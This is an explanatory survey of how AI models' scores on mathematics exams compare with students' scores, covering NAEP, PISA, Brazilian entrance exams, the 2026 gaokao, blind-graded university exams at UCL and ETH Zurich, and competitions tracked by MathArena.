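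The most detailed instruction changed scores the most, but even a model that followed it perfectly would not reproduce an average student's score. If 60% of students get each question on a test right, an average student will probably succeed on any given question, so a model following the instruction answers all of them correctly and scores 100%. If 40% of students get each question right, the same model scores zero. The instruction turns a probability into a yes or a no, which removes an average student's mix of right and wrong answers. Acquaye and colleagues simulated students of varying proficiency and got much closer to the real success rates on NAEP questions.

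Srivatsa and colleagues suggest three checks for anyone who wants to use a model in place of a pupil: its ability should be close to the grade average, rise from grade to grade, and stay stable when the prompt changes. The second check doesn't fit their measurements, which use a separate scale for each grade, so a model that imitated every grade perfectly would be at the 50th percentile each time. Their example of a model that fails this check is also unreliable, because it puts Mistral-7B at percentiles of 38.3, 17.0 and 40.5, but their main results put it at 63.7, 43.5 and 63.7.

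### PISA and the falling student average

The best-known international test is PISA, which is run for 15-year-olds by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It tests whether students can apply what they know to practical problems. In the OECD's *Putting AI to the test* (2023), GPT-3.5 solved 35% of a set of PISA mathematics tasks in November 2022, and GPT-4 solved 40% in March 2023, while students solved 51% on average. Both models did better than the average student in reading and science.

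These figures look odd next to Wei's results. GPT-4 was 11 points behind students on PISA tasks but 28 points ahead of them on NAEP questions, even though the NAEP questions were harder for the students who took them. GPT-4 took the two tests more than a year apart, and OpenAI updated it in between. PISA tasks also tend to include charts, maps and diagrams, and the public version of GPT-4 couldn't read images in March 2023. Whatever the causes, how GPT-4 compared with the average student varied between tests, even within school mathematics. The PISA result is also out of date, since OpenAI's later GPT-5 has solved 20 PISA problems.

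Student performance has also changed, with average mathematics scores across OECD countries falling by 22 points between 2015 and 2025. Nine of those points were lost after 2022. The OECD equates the 22-point drop with just over one year of learning. The latest average, 463 points, is the lowest that PISA has recorded, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*.

A fall of this size raises a model's rank among students even if the model stays the same. PISA's designers originally set the scale so that the standard deviation among students in OECD countries was 100 points. On that basis, a model that matched the average student in 2015 would be at about the 59th percentile in 2025. If half the students used to get a question right, around 45% would now be expected to. A study that compares a current model with students' results from an old test may therefore be using students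 who were better at mathematics than today's.

The OECD average also covers very different groups of students. Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*, gives these mathematics averages:

| Students | Average score in mathematics |
|---|---|
| Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang (China) | 612 |
| Singapore | 563 |
| Japan | 525 |
| Estonia | 508 |
| United Kingdom | 488 |
| United States | 463 |
| Brazil | 377 |
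| Rwanda | 312 |

A model that scored 463 would equal the average American student, trail the average Singaporean by 100 points and lead the average Rwandan by 151. Scores also vary widely within countries, and Schleicher reports that the gap between high and low performers is the widest PISA has recorded. In the recent decline, the mathematics scores of advantaged students in OECD countries fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025, while those of disadvantaged students showed no statistically significant change. A national average alone doesn't show whether a model outscored nearly all of a country's students or only the weaker half.

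GPT-4's 40% can't be placed in the table above because it is a share of tasks solved, and converting it to PISA points would require knowing the difficulty of each task. The students' 51% can't be converted for the same reason. The two percentages show only that the average student solved more of those tasks than GPT-4 did.

### Brazilian university entrance exams

University entrance exam results are more likely than PISA or NAEP results to show what students can do when they try, because only the entrance exams have consequences for the students who take them. Brazil's national exam, ENEM, is one of the largest entrance exams, with more than four million candidates in 2024.

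*Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) contains 4,515 multiple-choice questions, 759 of them in mathematics, from ENEM and four other Brazilian entrance exams held between 1981 and 2025. In August 2025, Godoy ran twenty models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on the whole set three times, once with a plain prompt, once with a role to play, and once with an instruction to reason step by step. This produced 270,900 answers.

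All twenty models beat the students' average on ENEM 2024 in languages, humanities and natural sciences. The models had the most trouble beating the students in mathematics, where GPT-4.1 Nano, the weakest of the twenty, scored below the students' average. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored at least 94% in every subject. Godoy took the student averages from an earlier study, so the comparison is fair only to the extent that those averages cover the same questions the models answered.

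Across all five exams, the models averaged 62.7% in mathematics, compared with 93.9% in the human sciences. Reasoning models had mostly closed that gap. The reasoning model from DeepSeek, an open-weight developer, scored 93.7% in mathematics and o3 scored 93.8%, more than 48 points above the weakest models.

The models also did worse on the two exams for engineering schools. Their average over all subjects was 86.2% on ENEM, but 68.1% on the exam for the Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica (ITA) and 61.4% on that for the Instituto Militar de Engenharia (IME). As an example of the difficulty, candidates in the 2020 IME exam had to find the sine of the sum of 100 angles, θ₁ to θ₁₀₀, that form an arithmetic progression and satisfy θ₁₁ + θ₂₆ + θ₇₅ + θ₉₀ = π/4.

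The key is that 11 + 90 and 26 + 75 both equal 101. In an arithmetic progression, any two terms whose positions add up to 101 have the same sum as the first and the hundredth, so each of the two pairs adds up to π/8. The full set contains fifty such pairs, so its sum is 50π/8, or 6π + π/4, and the sine of that is √2/2. Godoy has student results only for ENEM, so we can't tell whether the models did better or worse on the engineering exams than the candidates, who are a much more selective group.

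Changing the prompt made very little difference. For most models, the three prompts gave results within one percentage point, and the largest gap was 1.6 points. In the NAEP experiment, by contrast, one sentence about average students lowered Qwen2.5-7B's result by as much as 81 percentile points. The wording of a prompt seems to matter much less when a model is meant to answer correctly than when it is meant to get some answers wrong.

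Godoy counts only final answers and warns that this may overstate what the models can do, since a model can pick the right option after faulty reasoning. The exams and their official answer keys are also public, and some have been online for many years, whereas the students saw each exam when it was new. Godoy therefore treats the scores as upper limits on how the models would do with unfamiliar questions.

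### The 2026 Chinese gaokao

Testing models on an exam that has just taken place can reduce contamination. Chinese news organisations do this every June with the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. Its mathematics paper is worth 150 marks, a large share of them for written solutions. According to *教育部教育考试院详解试题* (孙, 2026), the exam authority kept the 2026 paper to 19 questions to give candidates time to think, and put more emphasis on the reasoning process.

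The education institute of the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News) tested eight models on all the main subjects of the gaokao, China's college entrance exam, for *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026). The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Spark X2, from the Chinese company iFlytek. Each model ran at its highest reasoning setting and had one attempt, with the same prompt and no follow-up questions. Two experienced teachers independently marked the written answers using the official marking rules, without knowing which model had written them.

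Claude and Spark tied for first place among the science combinations, with 708 marks out of 750. That would put them among the top candidates in Guangdong, whose exact results the province does not publish. In mathematics, most models had similar accuracy on the easy and medium questions but differed more on the hardest ones. Spark received 15 of the 17 marks for the final problem, losing two because it used notation from university mathematics in one place.

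Two other tests that June reported marks for the whole mathematics paper:

| Test | Model | Mark out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| The Beijing News, national paper I | Spark | 148 |
| Zhidongxi, national paper I | Tencent's Yuanbao | 150 |
| Zhidongxi, national paper II | Tencent's Yuanbao | 150 |

Both reports warrant some caution. The 148 comes from 网易's *大模型高考放榜* (2026), an article on the web portal NetEase that promotes iFlytek's products and ranks Spark first of six models, ahead of Kimi, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and ChatGPT. Yuanbao's full marks come from 智东西's *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026), published by the technology news site Zhidongxi. The article praises Yuanbao warmly and compares it with unnamed rivals. Still, near-perfect marks are plausible for 2026 models, given the results at the International Mathematical Olympiad a month later.

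An answer can earn full marks even if some of its working is unsound. Question 7 of paper I is about the 108 pagodas at Qingtongxia, which stand in twelve rows of 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19. Candidates must sort these twelve numbers into six pairs whose sums form an arithmetic sequence with a positive step d, and then choose d from 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the smallest sum is s, the six sums add up to 6s + 15d = 108, so 2s + 5d = 36.

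Yuanbao tried the options one by one. A step of 8 makes s negative. A step of 6 gives s = 3, but the smallest possible sum is 1 + 3 = 4. A step of 2 gives s = 13, which is impossible because the sum of two odd numbers is even. That leaves 4, and the pairs (3, 5), (1, 11), (3, 13), (5, 15), (7, 17) and (9, 19) show that it works. This is a good way to answer a multiple-choice question, and many candidates do the same, but it only works when the options are given.

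On question 11, also multiple choice, Yuanbao wrote that exactly five lines met a condition when there were more. On question 14, where candidates write only the final answer, it divided by an expression without checking that the expression wasn't zero. Neither slip changed the answer, so Yuanbao lost no marks. A marker could have deducted marks for both if the questions had required proofs.

Models can also lose marks on correct answers if they skip steps or use methods from beyond the school syllabus. The teachers in the newspaper's trial noted that some models did this. These lost marks reflect how well a model followed the conventions of a Chinese school exam, which candidates spend years practising.

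A new exam doesn't completely rule out contamination either. 羊城晚报 pieced its questions together from several versions circulating online and acknowledges that they may differ slightly from the real papers. By then people were also sharing solutions. The models couldn't have learned these in training, but the newspaper used their web versions, which can often search the internet.

The teachers in the trial marked only scripts from models. Hiding the models' names kept the teachers from favouring one company over another, but the trial couldn't show whether they marked the models more strictly or more leniently than the official examiners marked the students. To find that out, a researcher would have to give the same graders a mix of model and student scripts.

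## University examinations graded alongside students' scripts

Universities set and mark their own exams, so they can have the same graders mark model and student scripts together, which wasn't possible in the gaokao trial. A lecturer can copy a model's answers onto ordinary exam paper and put the script in with the students'.

In an early example, *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), researchers copied out ChatGPT's answers by hand, and teaching assistants graded them along with the students' papers without knowing about the experiment. For the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, the researchers used the same marking scheme without blind grading and estimated that it would have matched the average student.

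This design comes closer to a like-for-like comparison than any in the previous sections. The model and the students take the same exam, so researchers don't need a statistical model to put different tests on one scale. The same people mark both with the same rubric, so a strict marker lowers both sets of scores, and both can earn partial credit. The university has every mark in the class, so researchers can calculate the model's percentile rank from the actual scores instead of assuming a normal curve. The students also have a reason to try, unlike the paid volunteers in the college algebra study. However, the model has no real time limit and hasn't attended the lectures.

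### ChatGPT in eight first-year exams at University College London

Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, applied this design to the whole first year of a mathematics degree, using the 2024–25 exams for all eight core modules. Each exam had four or five multi-part questions worth 100 marks in total, for 33 questions overall. Students sat the exams without notes.

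In March 2025, the researchers sent each question separately to the version of GPT-4o that the ChatGPT website then used. They told it to answer as a mathematics undergraduate in a UK exam and to be precise, thorough and concise. They gave it no lecture notes or past papers. One question referred to a diagram, which they described in words. They requested eight answers to each question and kept the first five complete ones, regardless of quality.

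This gave them 165 answers, which they copied by hand into 40 scripts, five for each exam. They scanned the scripts and uploaded them to the university's marking platform, where the usual markers graded them along with the students' work. As far as Walker and colleagues know, the markers were unaware of the extra scripts when they began. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating undergraduate mathematics examinations in the era of generative AI* (2025), had the slightly stronger wording "at the time of marking", so a marker may have noticed something while grading.

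The comparison group was the 128 students who sat all eight exams. Leaving out students who missed an exam may have raised the student average a little, if those students tended to be weaker.

| Module | ChatGPT mean | Student mean | ChatGPT's lead | ChatGPT standard deviation | Student standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariable Calculus | 86.2 | 63.7 | +22.5 | 4.9 | 15.5 |
| Real Analysis | 81.4 | 67.2 | +14.2 | 4.4 | 19.0 |
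| Mechanics and Dynamics | 71.6 | 65.5 | +6.1 | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| Applied Mathematics | 74.2 | 69.4 | +4.8 | 3.4 | 16.8 |
| Calculus and Probability | 76.8 | 75.4 | +1.4 | 3.5 | 14.2 |
| Groups and Matrices | 63.6 | 70.6 | −7.0 | 6.5 | 15.4 |
| Logic and Linear Algebra | 61.4 | 74.0 | −12.6 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| Integration | 53.8 | 66.8 | −13.0 | 4.4 | 24.8 |
| Overall | 71.1 | 69.1 | +2.0 | 1.5 | 15.1 |

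ChatGPT's overall mark of 71.1 was just above the UK threshold of 70 for a first-class degree, and the students' average of 69.1 was just below it. Although these marks fall in different degree classes, the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If the students' marks followed a normal distribution, ChatGPT would be at about the 55th percentile.

The test behind the p-value treats ChatGPT's mean of 71.1 as exact. The standard error of the students' mean is 15.1/√128, or 1.3 marks, so a gap of 2.0 is about 1.5 standard errors. But ChatGPT's mean is also an estimate, based on only five answers per question. Allowing for that, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about one mark in the students' favour to about five in ChatGPT's. ChatGPT was therefore close to the average student overall, but the study does not show that the two were equal.

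The overall averages also hide large differences between modules. ChatGPT's module means ranged from 53.8 to 86.2, while the students' ranged only from 63.7 to 75.4. The gaps in Integration, Logic and Linear Algebra, Multivariable Calculus and Real Analysis, all of more than 12 marks, are too large to attribute to chance.

ChatGPT did best in Multivariable Calculus, the module in which students did worst. The exam included a programming question, which ChatGPT answered almost perfectly every time. That explains only part of its lead over the students, because it did even better on another question that involved no programming.

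### Why ChatGPT's overall marks varied so little

The standard deviation of the overall mark was ten times as large for the students as for ChatGPT, mostly because of how Walker and colleagues combined ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT answered each question in isolation, so they could pair any answer to one question with any answer to another. A four-question exam with five answers to each question gives 5⁴ = 625 possible scripts, and the 33 questions together give about 10²³ possible first-year records. In nearly all of these, good answers to some questions offset poor answers to others, so the averages are close together.

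If a solver's marks in eight modules are independent, with standard deviations s₁ to s₈, the standard deviation of their average is:

√(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₈²) / 8

The formula assumes that marks in different modules are independent. It gives 1.5 for ChatGPT, which matches the table, and 6.2 for the students, whose actual figure was 15.1. The students' figure is higher because their marks are correlated. Someone who is strong in Real Analysis is usually strong in Integration too, so a good student has few low marks to offset the high ones. The 15.1 figure implies an average correlation of about 0.74 between students' marks in two modules.

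The module rows allow a fairer comparison. ChatGPT's standard deviations there average 4.2 and the students' 17.1, so the students' marks were about four times as spread out, not ten. Even that ratio is inflated, because the same cancelling happens between questions within an exam. If four questions have equally spread marks, the standard deviation of the total is half as large when the marks are independent as when they are perfectly correlated. Walker and colleagues found that ChatGPT's marks usually varied less than the students' on individual questions too, so some of the difference is real.

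In the earlier version of the paper, Walker and colleagues used the narrow spread to argue that these exams would fail to distinguish between students who sat them unsupervised with ChatGPT. But students would use different models and prompts, and the better students would catch some of the errors. In the revised version, Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the low variability may not carry over to real use. The average mark is a stronger argument against unsupervised exams, since a student who understood nothing could have copied out ChatGPT's answers and expected about 71%.

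### Marks lost for methods beyond the course

ChatGPT's worst result was in Integration, where it scored 53.8 against the students' 66.8. The module builds the theory of integration rigorously from its definitions. Walker and colleagues found in the marked scripts that ChatGPT had relied on results that mathematics students usually meet in their third year.

An invented example shows why a marker might object. Suppose the question is to prove that the integral of xⁿ/(1 + x) from 0 to 1 tends to zero as n grows. A first-year student can note that the function lies between 0 and xⁿ on this interval, so its integral lies between 0 and 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero. A more advanced student could quote the dominated convergence theorem, which allows the limit to be taken inside the integral when one integrable function bounds the whole sequence. Here the constant 1 is such a bound, and the sequence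 tends to zero everywhere except at x = 1, so the integral tends to zero.

Both proofs are correct, but the second assumes a theorem much harder to prove than the statement itself. The exam is supposed to test whether students can build such arguments from the definitions they have learned, and quoting the theorem skips that work. Quoting advanced theorems also risks circular reasoning, because their proofs may depend on the result the student has to prove.

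Students know which results their course has covered, but ChatGPT was told only that it was answering as an undergraduate. Its low mark in Integration therefore reflects this missing information as well as its ability to integrate. If it had matched the students in Integration, its overall mark would have been about 1.6 higher. The problem didn't arise in Real Analysis, where ChatGPT scored 81.4, even though that course is just as strict about starting from basic properties.

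The same thing can happen at other levels, as with the two marks that Spark lost in the gaokao trial. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) gave five models 272 proof problems from late undergraduate and early graduate courses. They had 48 people with doctoral-level training grade the answers, and told them to give full marks to any complete proof, even if it took an unexpected route. Each proof was worth one mark, and the graders still often deducted between 0.5 and 0.75 when a model used an advanced theorem to avoid the central part of a derivation, or assumed that something was finite when the problem didn't say so.

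These deductions cover two different faults. In one algorithms problem, models assumed that a graph was finite to make an induction work, which is an error in any course. The other fault is quoting a true theorem that the class hasn't reached, which breaks the exam's conventions. Gonzalez and colleagues don't separate the marks lost to each, and they had no student scripts, so their results can't show whether models break these conventions more often than students do.

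### Recurring errors in ChatGPT's scripts

Walker and colleagues also describe mistakes unrelated to the syllabus. One question asked whether the invertible 2 × 2 matrices with positive determinant and positive trace (the sum of the two entries on the main diagonal) form a subgroup of all invertible 2 × 2 matrices. To be a subgroup, the set must contain the identity matrix, the product of any two members, and the inverse of each member.

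ChatGPT sometimes "proved" that the set is a subgroup. At other times it correctly answered that it isn't, but gave a counterexample that didn't work. The following matrix does:

A = [1 −1; 1 0], with the semicolon separating the rows.

Its determinant is 1 × 0 − (−1) × 1 = 1 and its trace is 1 + 0 = 1, so A belongs to the set. Multiplying A by itself gives:

A² = [0 −1; 1 −1]

The determinant of A² is still 1, but its trace is 0 + (−1) = −1, so A² is outside the set. Since A² is a product of two members, the set is not a subgroup.

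This question is easy to get wrong because all but one of the conditions hold. The identity matrix has determinant 1 and trace 2. The trace of a 2 × 2 matrix's inverse is the original trace divided by the determinant, so it stays positive. The product of two members always has a positive determinant, because determinants multiply, but its trace can be zero or negative.

Diagonal matrices, the simplest to try, don't reveal the failure either. Those in the set have two positive diagonal entries, so the product of any two is also in the set. A solver has to look for something more like a rotation. For any 2 × 2 matrix A, the trace of A² equals the square of the trace of A minus twice the determinant of A, so any member whose squared trace is less than twice its determinant is a counterexample.

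Another of ChatGPT's weaknesses was failing to use an earlier part of a question. In one number theory problem, students first had to solve 7x ≡ 1 (mod 40), which means finding an x for which 7x leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. ChatGPT did this correctly every time. The answer is 23, since 7 × 23 = 161 = 4 × 40 + 1. This answer helps with the next part, which was to solve y⁷ ≡ 12 (mod 41). Raising both sides to the power 23 gives y¹⁶¹ ≡ 12²³. By Fermat's little theorem, y⁴⁰ ≡ 1 (mod 41), so y¹⁶¹ ≡ y and therefore y ≡ 12²³ ≡ 35.

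ChatGPT identified the theorem as relevant but often misapplied it. It tended to restart the calculation instead of using the 23 it had already found, and to mix up 40 and 41. It earned few marks for this part.

It also often did not follow explicit instructions. In a logic question that required rewriting a formula without certain symbols, it frequently kept using them. In routine calculations, such as finding eigenvalues from a quadratic equation, it usually got the algebra right but then made a slip in the final numbers. It lost few marks for these slips under UCL's marking, but would have received no marks for those calculations if only the final answers had been scored.

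Walker and colleagues divided the exams into 150 parts and sorted them by the kind of work involved. ChatGPT averaged 82% on both factual knowledge and comprehension, 76% on routine procedures and 67% on applying knowledge to new situations. About half of all its answers earned full marks and the rest were spread fairly evenly over the lower scores, so these averages don't describe a typical answer well.

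### A blind-graded algorithms course at ETH Zurich

The UCL study tested a single model on first-year work. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (Ding, Soldà and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAI models on harder problems from a third-year course in the theory of algorithms at ETH Zurich, in which students design algorithms and prove that they work. The course has two take-home exams with four exercises each. Students have two weeks per exam and can use all the course materials. The first exam had 134 student submissions and the second had 122.

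A member of the teaching team who did no grading gave each exercise to GPT-4o and to the reasoning model o1-preview, and submitted the best of three answers. They supplied results from the lecture notes only when an exercise explicitly required them. They also removed giveaway formatting, such as repeated problem statements and long lists of bullet points, but did not change the reasoning. After the researchers revealed the experiment, only one grader reported having been suspicious.

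| Exam | Pass mark | GPT-4o | Students below GPT-4o | o1-preview | Students below o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 46% | 18% | 62% | 36% |
| Second | 60% | 56% | 6% | 92% | 58% |

GPT-4o narrowly failed both exams and o1-preview passed both. The second exam was easier, and most students did very well on it. More than three-quarters of students got full marks on one exercise. GPT-4o therefore ranked lower on the second exam than on the first, although it scored ten points higher, and o1-preview's 92% was only slightly better than the median.

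An expert chose the best of three answers, which helped both models. A student with three answers from ChatGPT might not know which one was right. GPT-4o's failure is more convincing because it happened even with this help, and o1-preview's scores are probably somewhat higher than its average attempt would have earned.

Ding and colleagues also used the graders' comments to count the exercises in which each model made certain kinds of error.

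| Type of error | GPT-4o (exercises out of 8) | o1-preview (exercises out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claim without enough justification | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong argument presented as valid | 6 | 1 |
| Mathematical error, such as faulty algebra or a missed special case | 5 | 3 |

The graders found GPT-4o's wrong arguments especially tiring to mark. An obviously bad answer takes little time, but these were confidently written and well organised, so the graders had to work out exactly where each one went wrong. The marking scheme didn't always require justification, so the graders didn't always deduct marks when it was missing, and the scores understate how often GPT-4o left gaps.

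Both models failed the exercise on point location (finding the region of a map that contains a given point), and they used the same wrong approach. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models may be poor at spatial reasoning or may have lacked knowledge from the course, but one exercise isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

They also wondered whether o1-preview was drawing on solutions from the internet. In the second exam, the lecturers had disguised a well-known problem about logical formulas as one about electrical circuits. o1-preview recognised the problem and gave a strong answer, while GPT-4o struggled. The researchers then gave o1-preview an exercise for which they could find no published solution, and its answer to one part sounded reasonable but was incoherent. This is consistent with o1-preview relying on published solutions, but the exercise may simply have been harder.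 Recognising a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form is also a large part of what mathematics courses teach.

The study's main weakness is that the students worked at home for two weeks, and the lecturers couldn't stop them from using AI. Some of the students' scores may therefore partly reflect ChatGPT's work, which would make the models rank lower than they would against students working without AI.

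This problem has since grown. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* that Richard Borcherds, a Fields Medal winner, no longer grades his Berkeley students' homework for correctness. He says there is no easy way to tell AI work from a student's, and that obvious AI mistakes are becoming rarer. Researchers who want scripts written entirely by students now need supervised exams like those at UCL.

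### Gemma 3 and class averages in three calculus courses

Dakshit and Sinha Roy (2025), in *Interpretability Framework for LLMs in Undergraduate Calculus*, tested a much smaller model, Google's open-weight Gemma 3. They chose it from three models they could run on their own computers, after trying all three on the first Calculus I exam. They then gave it nine exams from Calculus I, II and III at a US university, where each course had about 50 students.

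The rubric gave 30% of the marks for choosing the right method, 40% for carrying it out, and 10% each for the final answer, notation and clarity. One mathematics lecturer used it to grade all of Gemma's answers. The answers were not mixed with students' scripts for blind grading. The researchers had only the class averages for the students, so they couldn't calculate percentile ranks or test whether the differences were significant.

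In the table below, Gemma's percentages come directly from its marks.

| Exam | Class average | Gemma | Gemma's lead in points | Gemma's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus I, exam 1 | 88.8% | 62.9% | −25.9 | 44/70 |
| Calculus I, exam 2 | 82.1% | 68.6% | −13.5 | 48/70 |
| Calculus I, final | 73.0% | 74.0% | +1.0 | 74/100 |
| Calculus II, exam 1 | 89.6% | 81.7% | −7.9 | 49/60 |
| Calculus II, exam 2 | 85.2% | 86.7% | +1.5 | 52/60 |
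| Calculus II, final | 72.9% | 80.0% | +7.1 | 72/90 |
| Calculus III, exam 1 | 78.0% | 84.0% | +6.0 | 84/100 |
| Calculus III, exam 2 | 80.3% | 74.0% | −6.3 | 74/100 |
| Calculus III, final | 71.3% | 74.7% | +3.4 | 112/150 |

Gemma beat the class average on five of the nine exams, including all three finals. But its lead on the Calculus I final was only one point, and with 50 students a class average can easily move two points by chance.

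Some of the figures are also unreliable. Dakshit and Sinha Roy report Gemma's score on the second Calculus I exam as both 48 out of 70 and 94.2%, but 48/70 is 68.6%. If the percentage is right, Gemma was about 12 points ahead of the class instead of 13.5 behind. They also ran the first Calculus I exam five more times to check Gemma's consistency, and it scored 59 out of 70 (84%) each time instead of the original 44. A score of 59 would put Gemma about 5 points behind the class instead of 26. Since all five reruns got the same mark, random variation probably doesn't explain the difference.

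The study offers some evidence on Walker and colleagues' expectation that course materials would have helped ChatGPT at UCL. Dakshit and Sinha Roy used a program to search a textbook and course notes for relevant passages and add them to Gemma's prompt. Gemma's score rose from 62.9% to 70.0% on the first Calculus I exam but fell from 74.0% to 52.0% on the second Calculus III exam. Badly chosen passages seem to have lowered the second score. Extra material therefore doesn't always improve a model's answers, though the results might be different for a stronger model given the complete lecture notes.

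The grader found that Gemma made many errors with partial derivatives and the chain rule, as well as simple arithmetic mistakes like those students make. It had particular trouble reading limits from graphs, and it often left sketches incomplete or omitted them.

### Results with newer models

The scores of GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemma 3 in these studies are out of date as measures of what AI can do. Walker and colleagues expected this when they published, and describe their result as a lower bound. The students' marks are still useful, because a researcher could give the same exams to a newer model and have the same department mark them.

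No one seems to have published a university exam study in which 2026 reasoning models were graded blind alongside students. The closest is *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026), which tested models on 100 problems from the final exams of 11 undergraduate mathematics subjects at Peking University. Experts graded each answer from 0 to 5, and Ju and Dong converted the results to a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4 scored below 60, while several reasoning models (o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored above 90. On 58 problems from the university's qualifying exams for doctoral students, o3-mini averaged 84.4, doing best in algebra and worst in geometry and topology.

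Ju and Dong give no student scores, so the models can't be ranked against students, and they warn that the models may have seen some of the problems in training. Even so, the gap between GPT-4 and the reasoning models is so large that ChatGPT's 71.1 at UCL is clearly a poor guide to later models. The reasoning models they tested are no longer current. On the harder proofs in Gonzalez and colleagues' collection, Gemini 3.0 Pro, from late 2025, produced essentially complete proofs for 86.4% of the problems, and GPT-5 Pro for 76.8%.

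When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and other newer models were tested on advanced mathematics questions, their answers to the same question still varied considerably between rounds (Ruhr University Bochum, 2026). After 20 rounds, 16 questions remained unsolved, and two models with longer reasoning then solved 14 of them. Repeating the UCL study with newer models would therefore still require several answers to each question, at least for the hardest ones.

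First-year exams may also have become too easy to separate the best models. If marks followed a normal curve with the UCL students' mean and spread, a model averaging 95 would be at about the 96th percentile and one averaging 99 at about the 98th. Small differences in presentation or in the choice of permitted theorems could decide which scored higher.

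## Mathematics competitions, from student medals to research problems

University examiners write for a whole class, so a good student can score close to full marks. Competition organisers write for much stronger students and set new problems every year. Many also publish the results, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) lists every contestant's points on every problem. A researcher who tests a model just after a contest can therefore use problems unfamiliar to the model and compare its score with the contestants' scores.

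The students who earned those scores are a small, trained elite. The 2026 IMO had 666 contestants in 117 national teams, according to MAA's *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026). Each country picks up to six students through its own contests and training camps. One of the US gold medallists was competing for the fourth time. A percentile rank in this group therefore reflects a much higher level of achievement than the same rank on a national test such as NAEP.

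### Answer papers and proof papers

Some competitions, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), mark only final answers. The AIME has two papers a year, each with 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as *MAS-OPD* (2026) explains. A blind guess is therefore almost never right. A student normally sits one paper, while researchers usually give models both. Students qualify for the AIME through the American Mathematics Competitions, and the best go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO).

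The USAMO and the IMO require proofs. IMO contestants get three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42.

How many marks a correct answer earns depends on the competition's format. For example, an invented problem might ask for the maximum number of regions into which 20 straight lines can divide a plane. The maximum is 2 regions for one line, 4 for two, 7 for three and 11 for four. These values fit the formula 1 + n(n + 1)/2, which gives 211 for n = 20. That answer would earn full marks on a paper that grades only final answers, but very little on one that requires proofs, because the contestant also has to show why the pattern continues. The kth line crosses each of the k − 1 earlier lines at most once, so the crossings cut it into at most k pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, so the kth line adds at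 most k regions, and lines in general position reach that maximum.

### MathArena's tests on new papers

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce contamination by testing models on competition papers within hours or days of their release. They ran more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven 2025 competitions. On papers that asked only for final answers, each model attempted every problem four times, and its score was the average of the four attempts. A program compared the answers with the key, a language model repeated the check, and a person reviewed any disagreement between the two.

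The table shows some of the results. HMMT is a tournament for school students run by Harvard and MIT students. A dash means that Balunovic and colleagues report no score.

| Solver | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 | IMO 2025, points out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.3% | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (open-weight) | 91.7% | 90.0% | – |
| Grok 4 | 90.8% | 92.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 90.0% | 90.0% | – |
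| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 82.5% | 13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 67.5% | – |
| Top 1% of student participants | 84.4% | 66.8% | – |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the top 1% of students on the two answer papers, and the other models outscored them. Models had improved quickly. Those released before September 2024, such as GPT-4o, scored below 10% on the same HMMT paper.

With so few problems, small differences between models could easily be due to chance. Balunovic and colleagues treat each answer as an independent trial with probability p of being right, so the variance of a score based on N answers is p(1 − p)/N. Each model attempted the AIME's 30 problems four times, so N is 120, and GPT-5's score of 95.0% has a margin of error of about 4 points. But a model that solves a problem once will usually solve it again. If all four attempts at a problem always had the same result, N would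 effectively be 30 and the margin would be about 8 points. GPT-5's lead of 10.6 points over the top students is larger than either margin, while its lead over DeepSeek is smaller than both.

All six models in the table also came out after February 2025, when students sat these two papers, so their developers could have trained them on the problems. Balunovic and colleagues flag such cases on their leaderboard. They also used student scores to look for contamination in the 2024 AIME papers. If students at some percentile scored 60% in 2025 and 65% in 2024, a model that scored 60% in 2025 should have scored about 65% in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points above the predicted level, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points above it. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest.

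Even a new exam may contain problems similar to older ones. Balunovic and colleagues found that eight AIME 2025 problems, mostly the easier ones, closely resembled problems already online.

In 2025, a model's score on an answer paper was a poor guide to how well it could write proofs, as the last column of the table shows. Grok 4 beat the top 1% of students on both answer papers but earned 5 points out of 42 at the IMO, where a bronze medal required 19. Many of its responses gave little more than an answer. GPT-5 came closest to bronze, with 16 points. For each proof, it wrote 32 attempts and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and human graders scored only the winner. One grader who looked at the discarded attempts estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without this selection.

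No model did well on the USAMO in the first tests in March 2025. A year later, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a follow-up paper on MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 earned 98% on the 2026 contest, or about 41 points out of 42. Frontier models were also scoring at or near the maximum on easier contests that grade only the final answer. The strongest open-weight model was DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

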